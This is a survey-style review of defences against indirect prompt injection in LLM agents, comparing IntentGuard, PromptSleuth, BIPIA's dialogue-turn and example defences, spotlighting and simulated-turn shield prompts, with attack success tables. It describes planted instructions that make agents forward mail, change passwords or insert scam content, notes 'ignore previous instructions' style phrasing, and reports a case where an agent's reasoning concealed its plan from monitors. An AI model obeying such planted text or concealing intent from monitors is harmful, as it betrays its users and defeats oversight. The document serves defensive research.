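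A later experiment may explain why the second list helps more. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first read an injection, then ran the rest several times. With reasoning off, 91% of the variation in whether Qwen3-8B complied was between situations and very little was between repeats of the same one, so the outcome was mostly settled once the model had read the injection. With reasoning on, the share between situations fell to 62%.

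The rest of the decision formed gradually. In the banking environment, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. A list written at the start will often describe a decision the model hasn't made yet.

This is also a problem for the theory behind IntentGuard. Kang and colleagues argue that a perfect analyser of a model's intentions must exist, because the model needs some internal process for recognising instructions. But if two runs from the same starting point can end differently, the model may have no fixed set of instructions it intends to follow at that point.

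### Results against attacks aimed at the defence

Kang and colleagues tested two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. They used AgentDojo and Mind2Web, a benchmark of 440 tasks for agents that operate websites.

The researchers ran four kinds of attack. The first used AgentDojo's fixed templates. The second and third, GCG and beam search, are automated searches for attack text, and the researchers aimed both at reasoning that would omit the planted instruction from the lists. In the fourth, PAIR, a model rewrote the attack and could read the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Its task was to get the agent to carry out the planted instruction without mentioning it in the plan. Because the last three attacks were aimed at the defence, the study is an adaptive test, unlike the original evaluation of Intention Analysis. The table shows the ASR in per cent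 without a defence and with IntentGuard.

| Benchmark and model | Templates | Beam search | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 46.8 → 4.3 | 48.2 → 3.9 | 62.4 → 3.9 | 72.3 → 9.2 |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 49.1 → 5.1 | 50.7 → 4.7 | 64.2 → 4.9 | 73.1 → 10.4 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 46.2 → 5.2 | 48.8 → 4.7 | 63.5 → 5.6 | 100 → 8.5 |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 48.3 → 6.1 | 49.7 → 5.8 | 62.1 → 6.4 | 72.6 → 10.9 |

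The strongest result is on Mind2Web, where PAIR hijacked the undefended Qwen3-32B every time but succeeded in 8.5% of cases against IntentGuard. PAIR still succeeded about two-thirds of the time in all four settings against PromptArmor, which uses a separate model call to find and remove injections.

With IntentGuard, the agents also completed more of their users' tasks under attack. Against PAIR, Qwen3-32B's utility rose from 46.4% to 68.7% on AgentDojo and from zero to 69.5% on Mind2Web. When there was no attack, IntentGuard did not change utility on AgentDojo, which stayed at 77.3% for Qwen3-32B and 64.9% for gpt-oss-20B. On Mind2Web, utility fell from 84% to 81% for Qwen3-32B and rose by half a point for gpt-oss-20B.

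Qwen3-32B solved 75 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks both with and without the defence, which is a bit surprising because the defence added a long demonstration and rewrote parts of the model's reasoning. Changes like that normally cause a model to solve a few new tasks and fail a few it had solved before, so this result needs replication.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on either benchmark. If each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks counts as one trial, however, the actual false positive rate could still be around 3%. At that rate, an assistant that handles hundreds of emails a day would face several unnecessary interruptions.

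A bigger reservation is that IntentGuard's own developers ran the attacks. Beam search and GCG did no better against it than the fixed templates, give or take half a point. An attack that can use the model's weights and knows how the defence works should at least match a template written without considering the defence. These two results are probably better evidence that the searches were weak than that IntentGuard is strong.

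PAIR is better evidence, since it did roughly twice as well as the templates. Kang and colleagues say that their adaptive attacks closely resemble the language-model search that Nasr and colleagues used on agents. But Kang and colleagues were also trying to show that their own defence worked, unlike the attackers who broke 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

### Does the list match what the model does?

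AgentDojo can check whether an instruction took effect, so Kang and colleagues could compare the lists with Qwen3-32B's behaviour under the PAIR attack. The table gives percentages of all the instructions they examined.

| | Not on the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5 | 5.3 |
| Carried out | 10.9 | 19.3 |

In the 5.3% of cases where the model listed an instruction that had no effect, manual inspection showed that it had tried to act but called the tool incorrectly. The 10.9% of cases where it followed an instruction without listing it are the dangerous ones, because origin tracing only works on listed instructions. This figure is close to the 9.2% attack success rate in the same test, so unlisted instructions probably account for most of the successful attacks.

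Kang and colleagues describe the analyser as unfaithful for "only 10.9%" of instructions. That description is generous, because the model neither listed nor followed most of the others. More than a third of the instructions that the model followed (10.9 out of 30.2) were not on the list.

Asking the model in a separate call would probably be worse, because a model can flag an injection there and still follow it during the task. Kang and colleagues generate the list and the answer in one pass so that both come from the same model in the same context, whereas PromptArmor and known-answer detection make a separate call with a different prompt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that, across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working on a task, it had also flagged that injection in a separate detection test. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection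 on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Keeping everything in one pass doesn't guarantee that an agent's actions will match its reasoning either. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a defence that inserts a warning into an agent's reasoning when it detects exposure to an injection. In 108 of 4,260 runs, the agent still acted unsafely after the warning. In a recurring pattern among these failures, the agent correctly separated untrusted tool content from the user's request in its reasoning, then disregarded the distinction in its next tool call.

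Jia and colleagues found a run in which an injection asked a banking agent to change the account password, and the agent's reasoning gave no hint that it would. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password. It then changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point. All six monitors that read the reasoning rated the risk as close to zero. A forced list at the end might have exposed the plan, but the experiment didn't include one.

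Another method tested doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself. It generates several continuations from a partly finished chain of reasoning and has another model judge the tool calls in them. With GPT-5 as the judge, this came very close to the best performance possible at each point. But each check needs several extra runs, and also a safe copy of the environment if the harmful call comes a few steps later.

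### When the user wants the email obeyed

IntentGuard treats every instruction in untrusted text as malicious, even when the user has told the assistant to do what the supplier's email requests. If the email asked for confirmation of a new delivery date, the model would list the confirmation, the software would trace it to the email, and recovery mode would remove the request the user wanted carried out.

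Kang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, using the example of completing all the to-do items in an email. They argue that the only secure solution is for the user to label the relevant text as trusted, which alert mode allows. This works if the user can recognise a bad instruction and doesn't approve everything out of habit. It works less well if the user marks a whole email as trusted and an attacker controls part of it, such as a quoted message further down.

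Some attacks contain no instruction. If the email gives a false account number for the next payment, the assistant can put it in the summary without following any instruction from the supplier, so its list of instructions to follow will include none from the email.

### What a closed API allows

IntentGuard is an inference-only defence that doesn't change the model's weights. It isn't black-box, because the application has to write the start of the reasoning, replace the marker at the end, and read the text in between. Someone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and Kang and colleagues used only open-weight models.

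Jia and colleagues note that many web agents run on closed APIs that give access to neither the reasoning nor prefilling. In their own tests, for example, they couldn't obtain the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary of the reasoning wouldn't be enough, since the application has to insert text while the model is still generating. Before choosing this defence, an API customer would need to confirm that the provider allows it for their model.

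A related method needs only ordinary prompts and answers. In *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues split the external content into numbered lines and put the user's instruction on line 1. The model must answer in blocks, each starting with the number and text of the instruction it is following. A filter then deletes every block that doesn't refer to line 1. The prompt includes two in-context examples because, without them, some models broke the format and the filter deleted correct answers.

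On a set of questions with planted instructions, this reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 1.9% on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 19% to 98% depending on the attack. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall in tests on three small open models.

These were text answers, though, which a filter can safely delete after the model has written them. An email agent would have to hold back each tool call until the filter had checked its reference. Chen and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the defence. An attacker who learned the line label could have the model attach it to the planted task, so the team tested a version that picks a random label each time. That stops attackers from copying the label, but not from convincing the model that the planted task is part of the user's request.

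### Comparing tasks instead of tracing origins

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) also focuses on intentions, but has a separate model check the input before the protected model receives it, so it works in front of any API. The checking model summarises the system prompt as one or more parent tasks and the input as child tasks, using two to five words for each. It then labels each child task as related or unrelated to each parent task, and the application flags the input if it finds an unrelated task. For example, if the system prompt describes an email assistant, a request to send an API token is unrelated to managing email, however the attacker words it.

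The table shows error rates in per cent for two choices of checking model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini: false positives | GPT-4.1-mini: false negatives | GPT-5-mini: false positives | GPT-5-mini: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel-Bench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptSleuth-Bench | 14.5 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| AgentDojo | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

PromptArmor missed 11.7% of the AgentDojo injections in the same comparison. On PromptSleuth-Bench, which Wang and colleagues built themselves, GPT-4.1-mini's false positives came mostly from inputs with several tasks, where it mistook parts of the data for instructions. GPT-5-mini largely avoided this but averaged 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-nano, a still cheaper model, missed 44% of injections in a small sample.

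PromptSleuth has trouble when the attacker's task resembles the legitimate one. Wang and colleagues mention booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one, which are nearly identical tasks. The mailbox attack looks like another such case. Another of their examples treats sending email as related to email management, so the hostile request to forward mail could pass as part of the assistant's job. Comparing that request with the user's narrower request for a summary would help, but IntentGuard doesn't need this comparison. It flags the instruction to forward mail because it came from the email.

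PromptSleuth's evaluation was also weaker than IntentGuard's. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who learns from each refusal, but their tests used fixed datasets. The checking model reads the attacker's text too, so an adaptive attacker would try to influence its summaries.

*IntentGuard*, by Cong, Qiao and colleagues, shares its name with Kang and colleagues' defence but describes a different one. It monitors an agent's actions and saves the user's request word for word. A "Plan Gate" then uses a language model to check whether the agent's plan is malicious or departs from that request, and a "Tool Gate" checks each tool call, both alone and together with recent calls. If a check fails, the agent rewrites its plan or stops.

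On Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agent tasks, this reduced the ASR to about 6%, compared with 61% for a defence that rewrites prompts. The test used five fixed types of attack. The gates inspect plans and tool calls, not the model's hidden reasoning, so they could work with a closed API. They add many model calls, since every action in a plan needs two checks and a rewritten plan has to go through the process again.

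## The BIPIA test of dialogue turns and in-context examples

Intention Analysis needs a second model call, and IntentGuard has to intervene in the model's reasoning. Rearranging the prompt within a single call avoids both and works through any API. Yi and colleagues tested two such arrangements on BIPIA, a benchmark they built for indirect prompt injection attacks and describe as the first of its kind. They released the study in 2023 and published it in 2025 at KDD, a data mining conference.

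### What BIPIA contains

In BIPIA's five tasks, the model answers questions about emails, news articles, tables or buggy Python code, or summarises a news article. Each prompt contains external content with an instruction planted somewhere in it.

BIPIA has 50 types of attack (30 for the text tasks and 20 for the code task), with five instructions of each type, for a total of 250 attacker goals. Some of the text attacks give the model a different job. Others make the answer unreadable to the user, for example by having the model translate it into a rare language. A third group is meant to insert specific content into the answer, such as an advertisement, a scam or false information. The code attacks are meant to make the model include code that spies on the user or damages their system.

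Yi and colleagues kept half of the attack types for training and half for testing, so the test set has 75 text instructions and 50 code instructions. They put each instruction at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the external content. The email task has 50 emails, which makes 11,250 prompts (50 × 75 × 3). The other three text tasks have 100 texts and 22,500 prompts each, and the code task has 7,500 prompts, for a total of 86,250 test prompts.

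The overall attack success rate (ASR) weights each task by its number of prompts, so the two news tasks and the table task carry 78% of the weight, the email task 13% and the code task less than 9%. The researchers used a combination of fixed rules, automatic language detection and a language model judge to decide whether an attack succeeded.

The model in BIPIA only writes a reply and has no tools, so the mailbox attack can't happen in full. The nearest equivalent is a supplier's email that gets an advertisement into the model's summary. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, criticise BIPIA for leaving out the loop of actions and observations in which real injections reach an agent. Yi and colleagues also removed attacks that could harm people's property or health, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the most damaging ones.

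All 25 models they tested followed some of the planted instructions. The average ASR was 11.8%, and GPT-4 had the highest at 31.0%. Models with better ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers suggest that capable models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Planted instructions worked best at the end of the external content, as in the mailbox example. Attacks that changed or added to the answer worked better than attacks that gave the model an unrelated task, perhaps because the model could follow them and still do the user's task.

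### Two ways to arrange the prompt

Yi and colleagues conjecture that injection works because models can't reliably distinguish information from instructions they should act on, and because they lack the awareness that they shouldn't carry out instructions in external content. The first problem alone could lead a model to follow an instruction in the supplier's email because it mistook it for the user's request, while the second could lead it to follow the instruction even if it correctly identified the email as the source.

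Their defences have one component for each problem. Boundary awareness is anything that helps the model identify where external content ends and the user's instruction begins. An explicit reminder is a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to carry out instructions in the external content. Other researchers don't always distinguish the two. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, describe boundary awareness as a system prompt that periodically warns the model about instructions in documents, which Yi and colleagues call a reminder.

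Both of the black-box defences include the reminder, and they differ in how they mark the boundary.

The dialogue-turn defence splits the prompt into two turns of a conversation. The application puts the supplier's email in the earlier turn and the user's request for a summary in the latest one. Yi and colleagues had noticed that models are sensitive to the most recent user turn, so they wanted the user's request there and the hostile sentence further away. (*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024), a later paper on this idea, adds a simulated assistant reply to the conversation.)

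The defence could backfire if the application labels the earlier turn as the user's, because models learn to obey text with that label. The model would then have only the reminder as a reason to treat the supplier's email differently.

The in-context defence keeps everything in one turn and puts worked examples before the supplier's email and the user's request. Each example has a task, external content with a planted instruction, and an answer that does the task as if the instruction weren't there. In the in-context defence that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline against jailbreaks, the examples showed refusals instead. A refusal would be wrong in the BIPIA test because the user's request is legitimate.

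Yi and colleagues took their in-context examples from BIPIA's training half, so the examples included none of the attack types used in the test.

### Results

The researchers tested both defences on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each task. The last column gives ROUGE-1 recall (the share of words in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer) on prompts without an injection.

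| Model and defence | Email | Web | Table | Summary | Code | Overall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 15.2 | 27.9 | 34.7 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, dialogue turns | 9.6 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4, examples | 10.4 | 23.8 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 0.6 | 24.1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 16.3 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 36.6 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, dialogue turns | 13.8 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 5.8 | 18.4 | 0.68 |
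| GPT-3.5, examples | 17.8 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 25.6 | 7.9 | 18.8 | 0.63 |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B, dialogue turns | 11.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, examples | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 21.5 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, none | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, dialogue turns | 13.8 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.63 |
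| Vicuna-13B, examples | 23.5 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 4.7 | 16.6 | 0.60 |

Dialogue turns lowered the overall ASR on every model, by between 30% and 50% of its original value. In-context examples worked less well on every model, and slightly raised the ASR on Vicuna-13B. Yi and colleagues' own figures for Vicuna-13B contradict their claim that all the black-box defences substantially reduce the ASR.

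The rise on Vicuna-13B came from the email, web and table tasks. On emails the ASR almost doubled, from 12.4% to 23.5%, which is too large a change to dismiss as noise. The paper doesn't explain the rise. The examples themselves contain planted instructions, so they may have given the model more of these to follow, but Vicuna-7B received the same kind of examples and its ASR on emails fell by half.

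Small differences between the Vicuna results deserve little weight, because the paper reports inconsistent baselines. In its comparison of 25 models, the undefended Vicuna-13B has an ASR of 12.9%, not 15.3%, and Vicuna-7B has 10.5%, not 12.4%. Yi and colleagues don't explain these discrepancies, which are larger than the overall rise of 1.3 points they measured with examples. Using the lower baselines would make that rise larger.

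The email results are discouraging for developers of email assistants. Dialogue turns helped GPT-4 considerably and GPT-3.5 a little, but had no effect on either Vicuna model. In-context examples helped two of the models and hurt the other two.

Dialogue turns seem to do little harm in ordinary use, since the ROUGE score rose slightly on three models and fell slightly on Vicuna-7B. Examples lowered it on all four, by up to 0.04 on GPT-4. But ROUGE-1 recall is a crude measure. It counts matching words whether or not the answer is right, and longer answers usually match more of them, so a defence could raise the score just by making a model wordier.

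### Where the improvement came from

The biggest change was on the code task, where GPT-4's attack success rate fell from 28.6% to 1.0% with dialogue turns and to 0.6% with examples. Yi and colleagues suggest that capable models are better at following the reminder and spotting the boundary when the external content is short, as it is in the email and code tasks.

This explanation doesn't fit very well. The emails are shorter than the code content, but GPT-4's ASR on emails fell only from 15.2% to 9.6%. With dialogue turns, the ASR of the much weaker Vicuna models on code also dropped to 0.2%, so the effect doesn't seem to require a capable model. A more likely reason is that the code attacks are conspicuous. Code that spies on the user has no place in an answer about a bug, so a model reminded to watch for planted instructions may easily leave it out. Even without a defence, GPT-4 refused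 some of the attacks that would have damaged the user's system.

With dialogue turns, GPT-4 improves by 10.5 points overall. The code task contributes only 2.4 of those points because it has so few prompts. Summarisation contributes 5.5, more than the other four tasks combined, and also accounts for about half of the improvement on each of the other models.

In BIPIA's ordinary prompts for the question-answering tasks (email, web and table), the user's question comes after the external content. The ordinary summarisation prompt has no user instruction at the end, so the last instruction the model reads can be the attacker's. This difference probably matters, and Yi and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why summarisation was so vulnerable to begin with.

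The dialogue-turn defence puts the user's instruction last in every task. This changes the order of the summarisation prompt, but the question-answering prompts already ended with the instruction, so they gain only a turn boundary and a reminder. GPT-4's ASR fell by 21 points on summarisation, but by only 2 to 6 points on emails, web pages and tables. Much of the benefit attributed to separate turns may therefore come from putting the user's instruction last, which an application can do in a single turn. A fair test would compare the two-turn prompt with a one-turn prompt that has the same reminder and order, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

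The ablation has the same problem. Yi and colleagues removed each component in turn on GPT-3.5 and found that the ASR rose both times, more so without boundary awareness. They conclude that the ability to distinguish boundaries may be the more important component. But removing the dialogue turns also moves the user's instruction in some prompts, and removing the examples also removes demonstrations of a model ignoring planted instructions, which teach the same lesson as the reminder. The experiment supports using both components together, but is weaker evidence for the conjecture about why injection works. The role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues are more direct evidence that models confuse sources.

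Adding examples beyond the first few didn't reliably help either. In the text tasks, Yi and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of examples and the attack success rate, which they attribute to the variety of texts and attacks. In the code task, however, fewer attacks succeeded as the number of examples increased.

### Fine-tuning the same model

The paper also includes a defence for developers who have the model's weights. Yi and colleagues added markers for the start and end of external content to Vicuna's vocabulary. They trained the model on prompts from BIPIA's training half, paired with answers that ignore the planted instructions. The best version used answers that GPT-4 had written to the same prompts without the injections.

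This training lowered Vicuna-7B's ASR from 12.4% to 0.5%, compared with 6.2% for dialogue turns. Its ROUGE score and its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, stayed about the same. Vicuna-13B's ASR was also 0.5% after training, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 5.2 to 4.6.

These attacks resembled the ones in training: the attack types were new, but the tasks and the method of inserting the instructions were the same. The near-zero rates also come from a static test. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that rearranging the prompt works nearly as well as training. Yi and colleagues similarly conclude that black-box defences lower the ASR but can't make a model robust, and they caution developers against relying on them without testing the whole application.

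### An attacker with ten tries

An ASR of 20.6% instead of 31.0% is a useful reduction if the attacker gets one try. But anyone who can send one email can normally send ten. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With dialogue turns on GPT-4, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 98% without a defence. Without the defence, about six emails would give the same 90% chance. On Vicuna-7B, ten emails give the attacker a 73% chance without a defence, 47% with dialogue turns and 5% against the fine-tuned version. Dialogue turns do little to stop a persistent attacker on this model because they only halve the success rate of each email. Fine-tuning does much more because it cuts that rate to about a twentieth.

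These numbers are only an illustration, because real tries aren't independent. The 20.6% is the share of many different prompts on which the attack worked, with each prompt run once, not the chance that a particular email works. Yi and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. The same email in the same prompt should then produce nearly the same answer every time, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by resending it.

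Differences between assistants would also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose half of all assistants never followed the planted instruction, and the other half followed it 41.2% of the time. The average would still be 20.6%, but ten tries against a randomly chosen assistant would succeed only about 50% of the time, because repeated tries would never work on the first half.

On the other hand, an attacker can learn from failure, and then the formula is too optimistic. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with a planted instruction that worked against Gemini 2.0 in only 4% of held-out cases. A program made small random edits to it and kept the best version found so far, so each try built on previous ones, unlike independent tries. After 100 steps, the instruction worked in 32% of held-out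 cases. An attacker could also skip the weakest goals, which BIPIA's average includes.

### Related defences on newer models

BIPIA's tests of the defences used models from 2023, which developers have since replaced with newer ones. Researchers still use the benchmark, mostly to score detectors, and sometimes with the old models. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) ran its BIPIA attacks on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B, although *CommandSans* (2025) used GPT-4o. Evidence on how prompt arrangement works with newer models comes mainly from tests of similar defences, not from reruns of the two that Yi and colleagues designed.

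The closest work on in-context examples is by Shi and colleagues. Their agent had access to private data, such as a passport number, and read an email or calendar entry written to make it send that data to the attacker. The defence added a description of prompt injection to the prompt, with examples of attacks that had succeeded and attacks that a model had resisted.

How well this worked depended heavily on the model. Against one type of attack, the ASR fell only from 97.6% to 89% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller model, but from 98.2% to 14.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Shi and colleagues think the more capable model could make better use of the examples. However, the results for Gemini 1.5 often failed to carry over to Gemini 2.0, where the researchers ran a different version of the attack, so current applications may not benefit.

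The position of the examples mattered too. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the researchers tried several versions:

| Text added to the prompt | Position | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4 |
| Description of prompt injection only | Before the email | 98.2 |
| One successful and one resisted attack | Before the email | 89.6 |
| Four successful and four resisted attacks | Before the email | 91.6 |
| Description of prompt injection only | After the email | 63.4 |
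| One resisted attack | After the email | 19.8 |

Eight examples before the email did no better than two, which is similar to what Yi and colleagues found in their text tasks. A single example after the email did far better than either, which again suggests that the last text in the input strongly influences the model. Yi and colleagues put their examples before the external content, which looks like the weaker position.

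However, moving the text after the email made ordinary summaries worse. An automatic quality score for harmless emails fell from 0.29 to 0.20 in one version and 0.12 in the other. The score hardly changed when the examples were in the system prompt. Each example added 100 to 200 tokens to every prompt, though the researchers expected little effect on speed.

Shi and colleagues compared two defences on Gemini 2.0, placing examples before the external content or a warning after it. They used three programs that search for effective attack text, first against the undefended model and then against the defended one. Without a defence, attacks from all three programs succeeded at least 96% of the time. With the examples, attacks developed against the undefended model succeeded 34% to 68% of the time, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 60% to 98% of the time. With the warning, these rates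 were at most 6% and 11%, respectively.

The researchers say the main difference between these two defences is their position in the prompt. But the warning also told the model not to reveal the user's private information, which the attacks were designed to obtain. That instruction would not stop an email from inserting an advertisement into a summary, and it could stop the assistant from sending someone's passport number to a travel agent even when the user wants it to. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the warning hard to use in a product.

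Dialogue turns are harder to transfer to agents. BIPIA's application has the email before it calls the model, so it can put the email first and the user's request last. A mailbox agent receives the request first and fetches the email afterwards. Chat APIs already put the result of a tool call in its own message, so the email and the request are in separate turns by default, but the request does not come last.

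An application can restore that by repeating the request after each tool result. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested this on AgentDojo. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it reduced the ASR by about a third, from 34.3% to 22.4%, which is close to the reduction from dialogue turns on GPT-4. In the workspace environment, where the agent handles email, the ASR fell from 13.9% to 5.4%.

Later tests have also used the reminder without the dialogue turns or examples. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, included it as a baseline on three open models, among them Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B. They argue that planted instructions often override reminders of this kind. A reminder relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions, which the attacker also relies on.

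Nguyen and colleagues found that defensive wording can still make a large difference. Their benchmark gives agents long command-line tasks and plants instructions in the files and program output they read. They tested 19 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a subset of cases where attacks were especially successful, adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. This was a larger relative reduction than either of Yi and colleagues' defences achieved on GPT-4, though how much it impaired the agents' ordinary work varied a lot between models. At a success rate of 14.3%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

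Yi and colleagues found that among the models of 2023, the more capable ones were clearly more vulnerable. Among the 19 models in the newer study, however, those that scored better on a test of knowledge and reasoning were slightly less vulnerable, with a correlation of −0.28. The two studies used different attacks and measures of capability, so the change may not be entirely due to the models. Even so, a developer can't assume that switching to a more capable model will make injection worse, or that it will do much to solve the problem.

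## Simulated dialogue turns that restate the user's instruction

The dialogue-turn defence in the BIPIA study moves the supplier's email to an earlier turn so that the user's request comes last. An application can also leave the email where it is and repeat the request after it. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Yulin Chen, Haoran Li and colleagues, November 2024) takes this approach, and its main version adds two simulated dialogue turns.

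Chen and colleagues noticed that attackers and defenders both want the model to ignore one instruction and follow another. They therefore took the structure of known attacks and put the user's instruction where the attacker's would go.

### The structure of the prompt

The defended prompt has the form

I ⊕ C ⊕ S ⊕ I

where I is the user's instruction, C is the external content, including anything an attacker has hidden in it, and S is a "shield prompt".

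In the mailbox example, the prompt starts with the user's request for a summary and the supplier's email. The application then adds two simulated turns. In the first, the assistant reports an attempted prompt injection, refuses to trust any of the instructions so far, and asks which one to follow. In the second, the user confirms the request for a summary. The model then writes its answer.

The application adds the same report to every prompt, so it doesn't need to detect attacks. When the email is harmless, the report gives the model a false warning.

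Three simpler variants use plain text without real turn markers. The ignore variant tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, then repeats the user's request. The deletion variant uses control characters that imitate erasing the earlier text. The fake-answer variant adds a one-word reply, as if the model had already dealt with the earlier text.

Telling a model to distrust all earlier instructions could also weaken the developer's rules in the system prompt. The experiments measured attacks and accuracy, so they wouldn't show whether the model still followed those rules.

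### Sandwiching and spotlighting

Two of the methods Chen and colleagues compared against are common baselines. One of them, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the external content, usually with a short phrase reminding the model that this is its task. It is essentially their defence without the shield prompt.

Spotlighting changes the external content itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms, each with an instruction in the system prompt not to obey the marked text:

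- Delimiters are symbols before and after the email.
- Interleaved marks are special characters between all the words, so that every part of the email carries a mark.
- Encoding converts the whole email into another representation, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Moving the email into another turn changes its position in the conversation, whereas sandwiching changes only what comes after it and spotlighting changes only how it looks.

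Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested spotlighting on OpenAI models from 2023. They used 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. Interleaved marks reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for question answering, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%. But GPT-3.5 did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4.

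They advised against using delimiters in practice, because an attacker who learned the symbols could imitate them. For interleaved marks, they suggested generating a new random mark for every call. If the mark has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. Changing the mark stops an attacker from copying it, but the model can still obey marked text.

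Hines and colleagues admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Shi and colleagues inserted a marker every eight characters in emails given to Gemini, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile text. If the same is true of other models, the markers may do little to help the model recognise where the text came from.

### Results on the models of 2024

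Chen and colleagues mainly tested three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Their direct test had 208 tasks in which the attacker controls the data the model works on. In one example, the task is to list synonyms for a word, and the injected instruction is to work out a sum. Their indirect test had 2,000 questions with instructions planted in the retrieved text.

The five types of attack were a bare instruction, the three techniques behind the simpler variants, and a combination of these. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the answer to the injected instruction, even if the model also did the user's task. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks, in per cent. The reminder is like the one in BIPIA, and the warning tells the model that attackers may try to change the instruction.

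| Defence | Direct: Llama 3 | Direct: Qwen2 | Direct: Llama 3.1 | Indirect: Llama 3 | Indirect: Qwen2 | Indirect: Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 90.0 | 69.8 | 62.7 | 97.7 | 89.3 |
| Reminder | 30.0 | 91.1 | 42.0 | 41.4 | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Warning | 36.1 | 88.3 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 98.3 | 77.2 |
| Delimiters | 57.5 | 81.2 | 63.1 | 52.9 | 93.1 | 86.4 |
| Interleaved marks | 53.7 | 85.9 | 55.1 | 49.8 | – | – |
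| Sandwiching | 29.8 | 44.9 | 29.0 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| Ignore variant | 15.1 | 10.8 | – | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletion variant | 26.6 | 34.9 | – | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Fake-answer variant | 14.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Simulated turns | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dashes replace figures that the paper prints identically for two methods or two models, which may be copying errors.

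Simulated turns had the lowest average in every column. In the indirect test, though, most of the reduction came from repeating the request at the end (sandwiching), which alone lowered the ASR on Llama 3.1 from 89.3% to 8.3%. The shield prompt stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded, and it didn't have to be written as a conversation, since the ignore variant lowered the rate to 1.5% or less on all three models.

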